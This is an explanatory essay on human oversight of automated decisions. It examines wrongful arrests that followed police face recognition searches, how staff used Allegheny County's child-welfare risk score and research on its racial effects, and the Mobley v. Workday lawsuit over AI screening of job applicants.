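Suppose that when the real culprit is in a line-up of six, a witness picks them 80 percent of the time. In an ordinary line-up, an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the other five people, known as fillers, so a witness determined to choose somebody will pick the suspect about one time in six. A pick is then almost five times as likely if the suspect is guilty as if they are innocent. But a face search selects a suspect who resembles the culprit, while the police choose fillers who resemble the suspect. A witness might therefore pick an innocent suspect found this way 70 percent of the time. A pick would then be only 1.14 times as likely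 if the suspect is guilty as if they are innocent, which makes it almost worthless as evidence.

The percentages are invented, but the problem is common. According to Dillon's complaint, a witness picked the wrong person from a photo line-up in more than half of the 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a face search. A detective who compares the candidate's other photographs with the security footage can make the same mistake.

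### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Cameras filmed her. Fargo's police had no face recognition software of their own, but police in neighbouring West Fargo had some and were investigating a similar fraud. According to Sottile's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*, West Fargo used Clearview AI, which searches billions of photographs collected from the internet. The search pointed to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, more than 1,000 miles away.

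West Fargo police had run a face recognition search on the photograph from a fake ID. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that when Fargo detectives received the result, they assumed West Fargo had also submitted the security camera images. This mistake would have mattered even if the software were perfect. The photograph on a fake ID may not show the person carrying it, so a correct match could still have led police to someone other than the thief.

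The Fargo detective, Lucas Heck, then looked at Lipps's social media accounts and driver's licence photograph. WDAY, a local broadcaster that obtained the police file, reports that he wrote in the charging document that she appeared to be the suspect, based on her facial features, body type and hair. Lipps says the woman in the footage differed from her in build, facial features and tattoos, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

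A North Dakota judge signed a warrant for Lipps's arrest on July 1. She knew nothing about it until officers arrested her on July 14, while she was looking after a neighbour's children. She spent more than three months in a Tennessee jail before officers flew her to North Dakota, her first time on an aeroplane. A court there set a $100,000 bond, which she could not pay.

Lipps's lawyer in Fargo, Jay Greenwood, used her bank records to show that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. On December 12, the prosecutor's office told Heck that the defence had produced evidence that might clear her. The Fargo police first interviewed her around then, and the case ended within days, according to KFGO, a local radio station. She left jail on Christmas Eve, after 163 days in custody. Although the law presumed her innocent, Lipps had to prove from jail where she had been, much as Robodebt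 recipients had to find old payslips to disprove a debt.

The Fargo police took longer to find their own mistake. In March 2026, the department still maintained that it had used the right safeguards. Then, more than eight months after the warrant, the police chief, Dave Zibolski, learned which picture West Fargo had used in its search. He apologised to the community for the damage to its trust but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open.

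Lipps sued the city and Heck in September 2026, asking for $10 million. Her lawyers say officers knew she lived in Tennessee and never checked whether she had travelled to North Dakota. Nathan Wessler, an ACLU lawyer quoted by A&E, says the police also had the culprit's fingerprints and DNA.

Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026) reports that Fargo denies all the allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the suit for good. Zibolski had earlier said that detectives took further steps "independent of AI", and the city's mayor pointed out that a court had found probable cause, the level of suspicion a warrant requires. Fargo was also not solely responsible for the length of Lipps's detention, since her own complaint attributes the months in Tennessee to alleged probation violations in an unrelated case. Her lawyers have seen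 an email telling North Dakota officials of her arrest on the day it happened, but Zibolski said the county had no easy way to alert his department when someone was jailed on one of its warrants.

Lipps lost her home, her car and other belongings while she was in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges in a way that lets them refile. In *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026), one of her lawyers, Dane DeKrey, said they had asked for a specific admission that she took no part in the fraud and had not received one.

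### Robert Dillon and the "93% match"

Dillon's case shows how a similarity score can turn into an accusation as officers pass it along. In November 2023, a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, with him. According to the complaint, an officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face search, apparently with those photographs, and the investigating officer recorded the result as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The sergeant allegedly did not mention how many other candidates there were, how they had scored or how poor the image was.

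The officer called Dillon, who said that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. A search of licence plate readers found no record of his vehicles in the county around that date. The restaurant's manager had described the suspect as a regular customer, but Dillon lived 300 miles away. She still picked him out of a line-up of six and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". The complaint alleges that the officer told the judge about the 93 percent and the manager's choice, but left out Dillon's denial, the plate search and the manager's description of the suspect as a regular customer.

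Police arrested Dillon in August 2024. He spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks, but he told ABC News that clearing the arrest from his record took nearly a year (*Man sues law enforcement*, 2026). *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reports that another man wrongly arrested in a Jacksonville investigation lost $45,000.

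### "Only an investigative lead"

Police departments and vendors had already responded to the risk of false matches by warning officers. Under the Jacksonville Beach department's written order, search results are "strictly investigative leads". Training materials for FACES describe it as an investigative tool only. Clearview puts a disclaimer on its search results, according to the ACLU of Ohio. A policy text from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) states that face recognition does not by itself establish probable cause. These warnings are correct, and an officer who followed them carefully would probably not have arrested Dillon.

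One weakness of these rules is that they forbid a conclusion without requiring any particular action. The Jacksonville Beach order, as Dillon's lawyers describe it, does not specify what evidence an officer needs before seeking a warrant, how to judge a probe image, how to build a line-up after a search or what to tell the judge. An officer who arranges a line-up can therefore sincerely believe he has followed up the lead.

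The warning may also fail to reach the people who act on the result. In Florida, the sergeant who ran the search was not the officer who applied for the warrant, and in North Dakota the people in those two roles worked for different departments. The ACLU of Ohio describes a Cleveland murder case in which police did not tell the judge who issued a search warrant that they had relied on face recognition. A disclaimer on the search screen does not help a judge who reads only a later officer's summary. It would help to require that every result be passed on with its probe image, a note of where that image came from, and the number of other candidates. Anyone who opened the file could then have seen Fargo's mistake about the fake ID.

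But in Florence, Kentucky, one detective both ran the search and drew the conclusion, so better paperwork would not have been enough. In August 2024, a man tried to cash a fraudulent cheque at a bank there. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026) reports that the detective, Ryan Kilmer, searched with an image from the bank's camera and got two men, one from a Facebook profile and the other from an old booking photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska. He chose Osorio, and the lawsuit does not explain why. Having two names should have been a warning, since at least one had to be wrong. Police jailed Osorio, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank. Kilmer's department also had a policy of treating matches only as leads.

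In November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith let Osorio's suit against Kilmer proceed. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes his ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". At this stage, he also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated clearly established law. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and no court has yet decided the facts.

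The ruling makes it riskier for officers to ignore the warning, but much depends on what counts as "uncorroborated". Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her in 2023 for a carjacking she had not committed. A witness had picked her photograph after the search, which looked like corroboration. The ACLU (2024) argued in a brief that such an identification is inherently suggestive. The judge found the arrest troubling but dismissed the suit against the officer in 2025 (Insurance Journal, *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest*, 2025).

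Advisory warnings also protect whoever issues them. When Dillon sued, the Pinellas County sheriff's office replied that results are "never 'matches'" and that liability "rests solely" with any officer who treats them as proof. The office may be right about the law, but an agency that can defend itself by pointing to its training materials has less reason to find out whether officers follow them.

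### Rules that bind the officer

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. They had run a face recognition search with a poor image and shown a line-up to a security contractor who had seen only footage of the theft. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody. The city settled his lawsuit in 2024 for $300,000, according to ReligiousLiberty.TV (2026), and agreed to change its rules.

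Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone based only on a face recognition search result, or only on a search result followed by a line-up. They may not hold the line-up unless they first have independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. The city also agreed to train its officers and to audit earlier cases in which police used face recognition to obtain a warrant. Indiana has a similar ban on arrests based only on a search and a line-up.

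These rules address false confirmation, which the advisory warnings do not prevent. Detroit's rules would have required the officer in Dillon's case to have other evidence before showing Dillon's photograph to the manager, and everything the officer had found pointed away from Dillon. The rules might not have protected Lipps, because nobody put her in a line-up and Heck could have argued that his own comparison of photographs was a separate step. A stricter rule would require evidence that does not depend on appearance, such as a fingerprint, a phone record or proof that the person was in the state.

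After the Lipps case, Fargo mostly changed who runs searches and who supervises them. Zibolski banned the use of other departments' systems, sent future searches to state and federal agencies, and required a monthly report of all identifications to a commander. A trained analyst would be less likely to search with the wrong picture, but a monthly review could come after a warrant has already been issued.

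It is too early to tell how well Detroit's rules work. Dillon's complaint lists three wrongful arrests there, the last in February 2023, and none since the settlement. But wrongful arrests can take years to become public. One that Maryland police requested in June 2021 did not become public until April 2026.

### What the police would lose

The case for the technology is that it can produce a suspect when the police have none. After Blake Story was shot dead in Cleveland, a regional police centre ran video footage through Clearview, which returned Qeyeon Tolbert as a match. Police searched his home and found evidence that led to a murder charge, but a judge threw out the evidence because the search warrant rested on the face match. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that he compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant.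 Prosecutors appealed. According to The Record's *Prosecutors say they can't obtain murder conviction after judge throws out evidence*, they say they cannot convict Tolbert without that evidence, and court records show that police did not identify him without the software.

If Tolbert is guilty, a strict rule could let a killer go free. Still, it seems right to treat a face recognition match like an anonymous tip. Police often act on tips, but they check them first, and a bad tip that a detective rules out in an afternoon does little harm. Rules like Detroit's let police keep searching and require extra work only before an arrest. They prevent a conviction only when that work finds no supporting evidence, and some of the suspects in those cases will be innocent.

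Nobody can say how often searches lead police to the right person or to a wrongful arrest. Individual successes like the one claimed in Cleveland and the 15 known wrongful arrests can't be turned into rates without a count of searches. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told Sottile that police are adopting new technologies, including AI, so quickly that "all agencies really have to rely on is vendor promises". A department could supply both rates by recording, for every search, whether officers pursued a candidate, what other evidence they found, and whether the person was later charged, cleared or convicted.

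## The Allegheny Family Screening Tool: a score for staff about families

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk score called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) since August 2016 to help decide which families to investigate for child neglect. Staff should treat the score as one piece of information among several, much as detectives should treat a face recognition match as a lead. Nobody has counted police face searches, but the county records its scores and decisions and has let outside researchers analyse them. The AFST therefore offers unusually good evidence on whether letting a person overrule a system protects the people it affects.

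The users are call screeners, who answer the county's child protection hotline, and their supervisors. The deployer is the county's Department of Human Services, and the decision subjects are the families.

### From a phone call to a score

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, describe how a report moves through the system:

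1. A teacher, relative, police officer or anonymous caller reports a concern. If the report alleges abuse as state law defines it, the county must investigate. Staff have a choice about the other reports, most of which allege neglect.
2. The screener reviews the allegation and looks up the children and adults in the county's Data Warehouse, which links child welfare files with records from the courts, the jail and other services.
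3. The screener runs the tool. For each child in the home, it estimates the risk that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates. It converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20, and the screen shows only the highest score in the household.
4. The screener recommends investigating or closing the report, and a supervisor decides.
5. If the county investigates, someone from a regional office visits the home. Neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score.

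According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the original model used about 800 data fields from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014. It also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The county later dropped that prediction because a new report might have little to do with serious abuse or neglect. The model does not use race as an input.

For some families, the screener sees a label instead of a score, and the software selects a decision by default. Under the rules in force in April 2024, if the score is 18 to 20 and the household has a child under 16, the label is "high-risk protocol" and the default is to investigate. If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, the label is "low-risk protocol" and the default is to close the report. In all other cases, the screener sees the score and there is no default. Supervisors can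 override either default, but Rittenhouse and her co-authors report that only closing a high-risk report requires a supervisor's explicit approval.

The score is a rank, which makes it easy to misread. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports that in a Colorado county with a similar tool, a child with a score of 20, the highest possible, had a 48 percent chance of removal within two years, and a child with a score of 15 had a 14 percent chance. More than half of the children with the highest score would therefore stay at home during that time. The Colorado display showed these percentages in a corner, but staff seem to have discussed only the score. Staff also often closed a report without contacting the family, who might never learn that anyone had reported them.

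### Removal as a proxy for danger

No database records how much danger a child is in, so the model predicts removal instead. Removal is a reasonable substitute in some ways, because it requires a court order and usually follows serious concerns. But it also reflects decisions by the agency and the court, which may have treated similar families differently.

Suppose the county investigated 1,000 Black and 1,000 white families, and children in 100 families of each group were in equally serious danger. If courts removed children from 60 of the 100 endangered Black families and 40 of the 100 endangered white families, a model trained on removals would rate the Black families as one and a half times as risky. Leaving out race would not solve the problem if other records, such as jail stays, differed between the groups. These numbers are invented, but Rittenhouse and her co-authors cite Michigan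 research in which calls about Black children were 55 percent more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment.

The inputs can also carry past disparities forward. A family whose neighbour has called the hotline three times has a longer record than a family with the same troubles whose neighbours have called less often. The longer record can raise the family's score, which makes an investigation more likely, and the investigation then adds to the record. The county's files also include a parent's use of public mental health services but may not include visits to a private therapist.

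It is hard to tell how much of the difference in scores comes from these effects, because removal records can't separate real danger from unequal treatment. Black residents make up 13.5 percent of Allegheny County's population, but more than half of the reports involve a Black child. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in danger, because poverty makes maltreatment more likely and Black families are more often poor.

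*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) points out that investigations also affect the outcome the model predicts. If an investigator arranged help that kept a family together, the data show only that the children stayed at home.

### When the score was wrong

From August 2016 until late 2017, a software fault sometimes gave screeners the wrong score because database queries returned zeros for some records that did exist. The county disclosed the fault, which allowed De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, to study how staff responded to wrong scores. An experiment could not ethically have created these conditions. They recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the displayed scores and the decisions that staff made. After excluding reports on which staff had no discretion, they had 11,802 reports from before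 and after the tool's introduction.

Staff paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after they began using it, but they chose different ones. Among reports that should have had a removal score of at least 18, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

They also noticed many scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30 percent of the rest. De-Arteaga and her colleagues think screeners were able to notice these errors because they could still see the original records, and many had learned to read them before the tool existed.

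Staff were worse at noticing scores that were too high, the error that harms families when an investigation would find nothing. In the middle of the scale, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with correct scores. They did better at the top, where the display labeled an investigation mandatory unless a supervisor approved closing the report. Even so, they investigated 57 percent of the families who received that label by mistake, compared with 66 percent of all families who received it.

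The "correct" score in this study is the one the model would have produced with the right inputs. The study therefore shows that screeners could often compensate for a calculation error, but not that they judged the families correctly. Among the families with scores of 11 to 15 that screeners chose to investigate, investigators who had not seen the scores opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, and for 15 percent of the others. This suggests that the screeners had noticed something real, although the same agency also decides whether to open a case.

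### What the workers changed

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares workers' actual decisions between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical policy in which the tool alone decided, and every child with a score of 15 or more was investigated. That policy would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated, while the gap in the workers' decisions was 9 points.

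That spring, the county gave the researchers a corrected dataset. The table shows the results of the new analysis, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng et al., 2022).

| Share of children investigated, in percent | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5 | 42.7 | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2 | 43.1 | 7.1 |
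| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9 | 50.0 | 17.9 |

The main finding held, since workers with the tool still produced a much smaller gap than the tool alone. But the gap was almost as small before the tool arrived, so the workers mostly kept the tool from widening it. The comparison is also imperfect because, with the corrected data, the hypothetical policy would have investigated about 59 percent of these children, while staff investigated about 47 percent. But the researchers had tried other cut-off scores in their original analysis, and the tool alone produced the larger gap each time.

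In the original analysis, the tool also predicted removals and new reports more accurately than the workers did, but with the corrected data it was slightly less accurate. Stapleton and his colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was better.

The researchers also watched and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in July 2021. One family had a score of 20, but its child was already in custody, so the screener saw no point in an investigation. Another had a score of only 11, but the screener recommended investigating because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, earlier truancy and dental problems. Five screeners said they took into account racial bias among hotline callers. One thought many reports about African-American families were "bogus". Nobody interviewed the families to find out whether such judgements were right.

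Human review does not always narrow racial gaps. De-Arteaga and her colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges widened the gap by overriding low and moderate risk scores more often when the defendant was Black.

### Guessing how the tool works

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), which draws on the same visits, reports that the screeners knew little about the tool. Most could not say what data it used, even after years of working with it. The county publishes documents about the model, but it deliberately told its staff little because it feared they would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted.

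Screeners tried to work out for themselves what affected the scores. They bet on what the next score would be, and some calculated a score with and without a particular family member to see how much that person changed it. In one case, they suspected that a score was high because it included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In other cases, they thought separated parents had raised the score by repeatedly reporting each other. One screener wanted an official way to remove a piece of information and see how the score changed.

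The county's 2024 review also reports that some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool, or did not want to do the extra work required to disagree with it. This matters for families because a screener may accept a score they believe is wrong. A study of 13 people can't show how often this happens, and workers may take more care when a researcher is watching.

### What families asked for

Researchers have studied the screeners far more closely than the families. An early exception is a series of workshops that Brown and four colleagues (2019) held with affected communities. Two of the five researchers, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, had built the AFST. As De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise it, people's views depended partly on a general distrust of the child welfare system and partly on whether and how the risk information was communicated to families.

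*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) reports research in which families and child welfare workers saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses of prediction.

Participants in another 2022 study by Stapleton and others were more critical. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that 35 people, including parents, lawyers, social workers and managers of non-profit organisations, took part in seven discussion groups. They worried that predictive tools would extend surveillance and strengthen the agencies' role in punishing families instead of helping them. They did not want models to use demographic data or postcodes, and they wanted affected families to have more say in how agencies use such tools. They also thought the money spent on the tools would do more good if it went to families.

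The county says these concerns "did not appear justified". It objects that the participants had not seen evidence that such tools narrow racial gaps, and that some of their comments were about child welfare in general. Those are fair criticisms of what the groups said about race, but they do not address the request for help. A parent who needs money for a safer flat still lacks it when the county chooses more consistently which homes to inspect.

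A high predicted risk of removal does not show what would make the child safer or whether an investigation would help. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) reports that workshops and reviews have repeatedly criticised these tools for focusing on families' deficits and ignoring their strengths. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes research that treats the system itself as a source of risk, because it subjects families to excessive surveillance and arbitrary decisions. The AFST score does not include the harm that an unnecessary investigation can do.

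### The county's case

The county argues that critics should compare the tool with what staff would otherwise do. Before 2016, screeners had access to many of the same records but could not review them all efficiently, and different screeners made different decisions. The county says they investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and closed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. (If these risk levels come from the model, as seems likely, the comparison partly assumes that the model is right.)

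Most other agencies use checklists that staff fill in by hand, and these also have problems. In a California study that the county cites, 75 percent of the children in a predictive model's highest-risk group later went into foster care, compared with 50 percent of a group of the same size that the state's usual checklist rated as highest risk.

The county also paid for outside evaluations. The first, summarized in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), compared roughly 31,000 children reported before the tool was introduced with 34,000 reported afterwards. Decisions to investigate became more accurate. But the full evaluation, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), found that decisions to close a report may have become slightly less accurate,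 mostly for children aged four to six. It counted a decision to close as accurate if nobody reported the child again within 60 days, but whether someone does also depends on who is watching the family.

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) reports that, under the revised model, staff investigated many more of the children classified as high risk. However, the share of investigated children whom the county accepted for services fell by 8 percentage points. That share also fell for abuse reports, which staff must investigate whatever the score, so the tool was probably not the only cause.

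Rittenhouse and her two co-authors have the longest series of data, covering 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. They disclose that two of the three researchers built the tool and still work with the county. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. Most of the improvement was among high-risk reports, where the display selects an investigation by default. The overall gap later widened again, but the improvement among high-risk reports lasted.

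The gap in removals also shrank by about 1.7 points, although that estimate is less certain. Staff closed fewer reports in which a child entered foster care within six months. These cases fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent of reports about Black children and from 1.5 to 1.2 percent of reports about white children.

The gap can shrink without fewer Black families being investigated. In the corrected data above, the share of Black children investigated hardly changed, and the changes are consistent with the tool leading staff to investigate high-risk white families they would previously have missed. Those investigations may be good for the white children, but they do not give Black families the relief from surveillance that the discussion groups wanted. The effect on unnecessary investigations depends on how they are counted. Among high-risk families, investigations that led to no removal within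 six months became more common, while those that confirmed no allegation became less common.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

All these studies compare periods before and after the tool was introduced, and most judge the agency by its own later decisions. Grimon and Mills avoided both problems in a trial in Larimer County, Colorado, that ran from November 2020 to March 2022. They randomly assigned households, with 4,681 children in total, to two groups. Teams of about five social workers could see the score for one group but not the other. The teams did not have to consult it, and no score triggered a default decision. The researchers then followed the children through statewide hospital records.

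Children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time (p = 0.068), just above the usual 5 percent limit. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also improved, and this result narrowly met the limit (p = 0.046). Families did not seem to be avoiding hospitals, since the total number of visits did not change significantly.

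The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or investigating high-scoring children more often. Their notes suggest that the score saved them some of the work of reviewing a family's history and let them focus more on recent changes.

The results on disparities are much weaker. The estimated differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by 50 to 80 percent, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. An earlier draft reported a highly significant result, which the researchers later traced to a problem with a software command. Among children with low scores, teams without the tool investigated Black children much more often than others. This gap disappeared when teams could see the score, but the trial included only 170 Black children.

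This trial is the best evidence that such tools help children, because it measures injuries and not just the agency's later decisions. It does not measure how families experienced an investigation, or how it harmed those where there was nothing to find. The Colorado teams also discussed a score they were free to ignore, whereas a screener in Allegheny may see a warning with a decision already selected. The trial therefore supports giving staff the score, but it does not test the defaults that seem to produce much of Allegheny's effect.

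### A display for the person scored

The AFST's display could do more for the family without becoming harder for the screener to use. Designers could start by asking what the family would point out if it could see the screen.

The family might first ask for reasons. The display could list the records that raised the score most, with their dates and sources, so the screener would see that the score included a father who was in jail. The family might also point out what was missing. The display could include a note that the county has no records of private treatment, and that the model receives the type of allegation but not the details. If the display had listed "no earlier reports" for a family whose file contained many, somebody might have noticed the software fault much sooner.

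The display could also show evidence against the score, such as an earlier investigation that found nothing, ten years without an offence, or several reports from the same hostile relative. The tool could require the screener to consider whether any of these applied before accepting a high-risk default. Showing "48 in 100 children with this score were later removed" would be harder to mistake for certainty than showing a score of 20 out of 20.

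Some of these changes might not help. De-Arteaga and her colleagues warn that a summary of the data could discourage staff from checking the original records, which is how staff caught many errors. Staff could also use the list of reasons to manipulate the score, as the county fears. The Colorado teams seem to have done well without explanations of individual scores, so a county should test a new display before relying on it.

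Even a good display leaves the family dependent on someone else to notice a mistake. Telling a family its score before a visit could warn a violent parent or reveal who made the report. These risks are usually smaller after an investigation has closed. The county could then send the family the main records behind the score, with the caller's identity removed, and give them a way to correct errors. A correction would come too late for that investigation but could affect the next score.

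### Why the screener is not enough

The evidence gives good reasons to keep a person in charge of the decision, but less reason to make that person the family's only protection.

A screener who wants to close a high-risk report needs a supervisor's approval, while investigating takes no extra effort. The feedback screeners get about their mistakes also favors investigating. Rittenhouse et al. report that screeners did not normally learn what happened to families after their decisions. The rare exceptions were deaths or near-deaths, after which screeners might learn that they had closed a report about a child in danger. Nobody told them when they had sent an investigator to a family unnecessarily.

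The skill that helped staff catch wrong scores may also fade. By July 2021, four of the nine screeners Kawakami and her colleagues interviewed had never done the job without the tool. They had learned to read a family's history with a score beside it, and nobody knows whether they would have caught the errors of 2016 and 2017 as often as staff did then.

An agency could regularly check a sample of decisions for both kinds of error. It could also ask families about their records after each investigation, since a mother knows whether a man listed in her file still lives with her.

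### From scores to case notes

The AFST appears to still be in use, since Rittenhouse and her co-authors described it as part of the county's current procedure in July 2026. Oregon stopped using a similar tool and California abandoned its plans for one, both partly because of concerns about racial equity.

Some newer research uses language models to read case notes instead of scoring families. Moon and her colleagues worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that feared it was keeping some families under supervision for too long. When a family enters long-term supervision there, the caseworker and the family draw up a plan with goals, such as a parent learning to control his anger. To find the case notes that dealt with these goals, the researchers used Llama 3.1, a language model they could run locally to protect private data.

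The model could help show whether a case was progressing or had drifted from its plan, but it failed to detect developments that required a social worker's judgement, which is where staff most wanted help. Using a model to track progress comes closer to what the discussion groups asked for, because it checks progress towards goals that the family helped to set and could help end supervision sooner. But the model relies on the caseworker's notes, so it cannot detect that a father finished his course if the caseworker never recorded it.

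## Job applicants and automated screening: Mobley v. Workday

In Allegheny County, a staff member reads every report and can disagree with the score, but people who apply for jobs online often can't tell whether anyone read their application or whether software scored it. Derek Mobley, who sued the software company Workday in 2023, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017 without getting one. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

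Workday is the vendor, the employers that buy its software are the deployers, and their recruiters are the users. The applicant is the decision subject, though he also operates a small part of the system when he creates an account and fills in a form. Like Robodebt's website, that part does not show him what happens next.

### From application form to rejection

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out the process as Mobley experienced it. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the features on the recruiter's side. A typical application goes roughly like this:

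1. The applicant clicks on a job advertisement and arrives at a Workday page on the employer's site. He uploads a résumé or types in his history. Some employers add a test of ability or personality.
2. The software may apply fixed requirements that the employer has set, such as a licence or permission to work in the country.
3. If the employer has switched on a matching feature, the software compares the application with the job. Workday's Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with the posting, and Spotlight measures how well an application fits the vacancy. A third feature, Fetch, finds past applicants whom a recruiter might want to consider.
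4. A recruiter looks at some or all of the applications and advances or rejects people. According to Mobley's complaint, Workday's website says the software can also do this automatically.
5. The applicant receives a rejection or hears nothing.

Employers differ in how much they leave to the software. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, cites a survey by the careers company MyPerfectResume in which 73 percent of employers used AI in hiring. Half said their tools automatically rejected "up to 50%" of applications before anyone reviewed them, which could mean anything from a few applications to half of them.

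Software that ranks job applicants can exclude people without rejecting them. If 1,000 people apply and a recruiter opens only the top 50 applications, the other 950 are never considered, whether they ranked 51st or last. The recruiter makes the decision, but only among the applicants the software ranked highest. Much of the Mobley case is about whether the employer or the software vendor should be held responsible for the result.

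### Can a software vendor be an employer?

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. His résumé shows that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, so software could detect clues to his race and age even if he stated neither. While working at Hewlett Packard Enterprise on contract, he applied there for a job that he says required the same qualifications as the one he was doing. The company rejected him the next month. He argues that people with depression are likely to do worse on the personality tests.

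The federal laws Mobley relied on cover employers and employment agencies, and Workday said that as a software vendor it was neither. The court dismissed his first complaint because he had not shown that Workday was an employment agency. According to Law and the Workplace (2024), an employment law blog, he added two more theories in February 2024, including that Workday was the employers' *agent*.

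Judge Rita Lin accepted the agent theory in July 2024. The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and other courts had held that a company becomes an agent when an employer hands it a traditional function such as hiring. Lin saw no reason to treat the function differently when software performs it. She distinguished software that applies an employer's criteria by rote from software that takes part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's software took part in the decision, and the rejections he received in the middle of the night supported that allegation.

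Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly builds a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be.

The ruling did not find that Workday had discriminated, because at that stage a judge assumes the complaint is true. Lin rejected the claims that Workday meant to discriminate but let the *disparate impact* claim proceed. Disparate impact is the theory that a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever anyone intended. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that from October 2026, employers in Connecticut can't use AI as a defence against discrimination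 claims.

### Who was scored?

In May 2025, Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which people must choose to join. The proposed group, quoted in Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, was everyone aged 40 or over who had applied through the platform since September 24, 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the legal bar for this step was low. Workday objected that its tools could affect people differently at different employers, partly because a tool might train itself on each employer's workforce. Law and the Workplace (2025) reports that the court replied that the applicants shared one injury, losing the right to compete "on equal footing". Workday had told the court that employers used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications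 in the relevant period. More than 15,000 people have joined the collective action.

The case grew again on June 22, 2026. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Lin allowed claims under California law even for applicants who lived elsewhere and sought jobs in other states or countries, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Workday had argued that the state's law did not cover these applicants. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that Lin called this argument "odd" because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of every state and country instead. She also kept a claim that the software screens people out using proxies for disability, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not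 followed the right procedure to add it.

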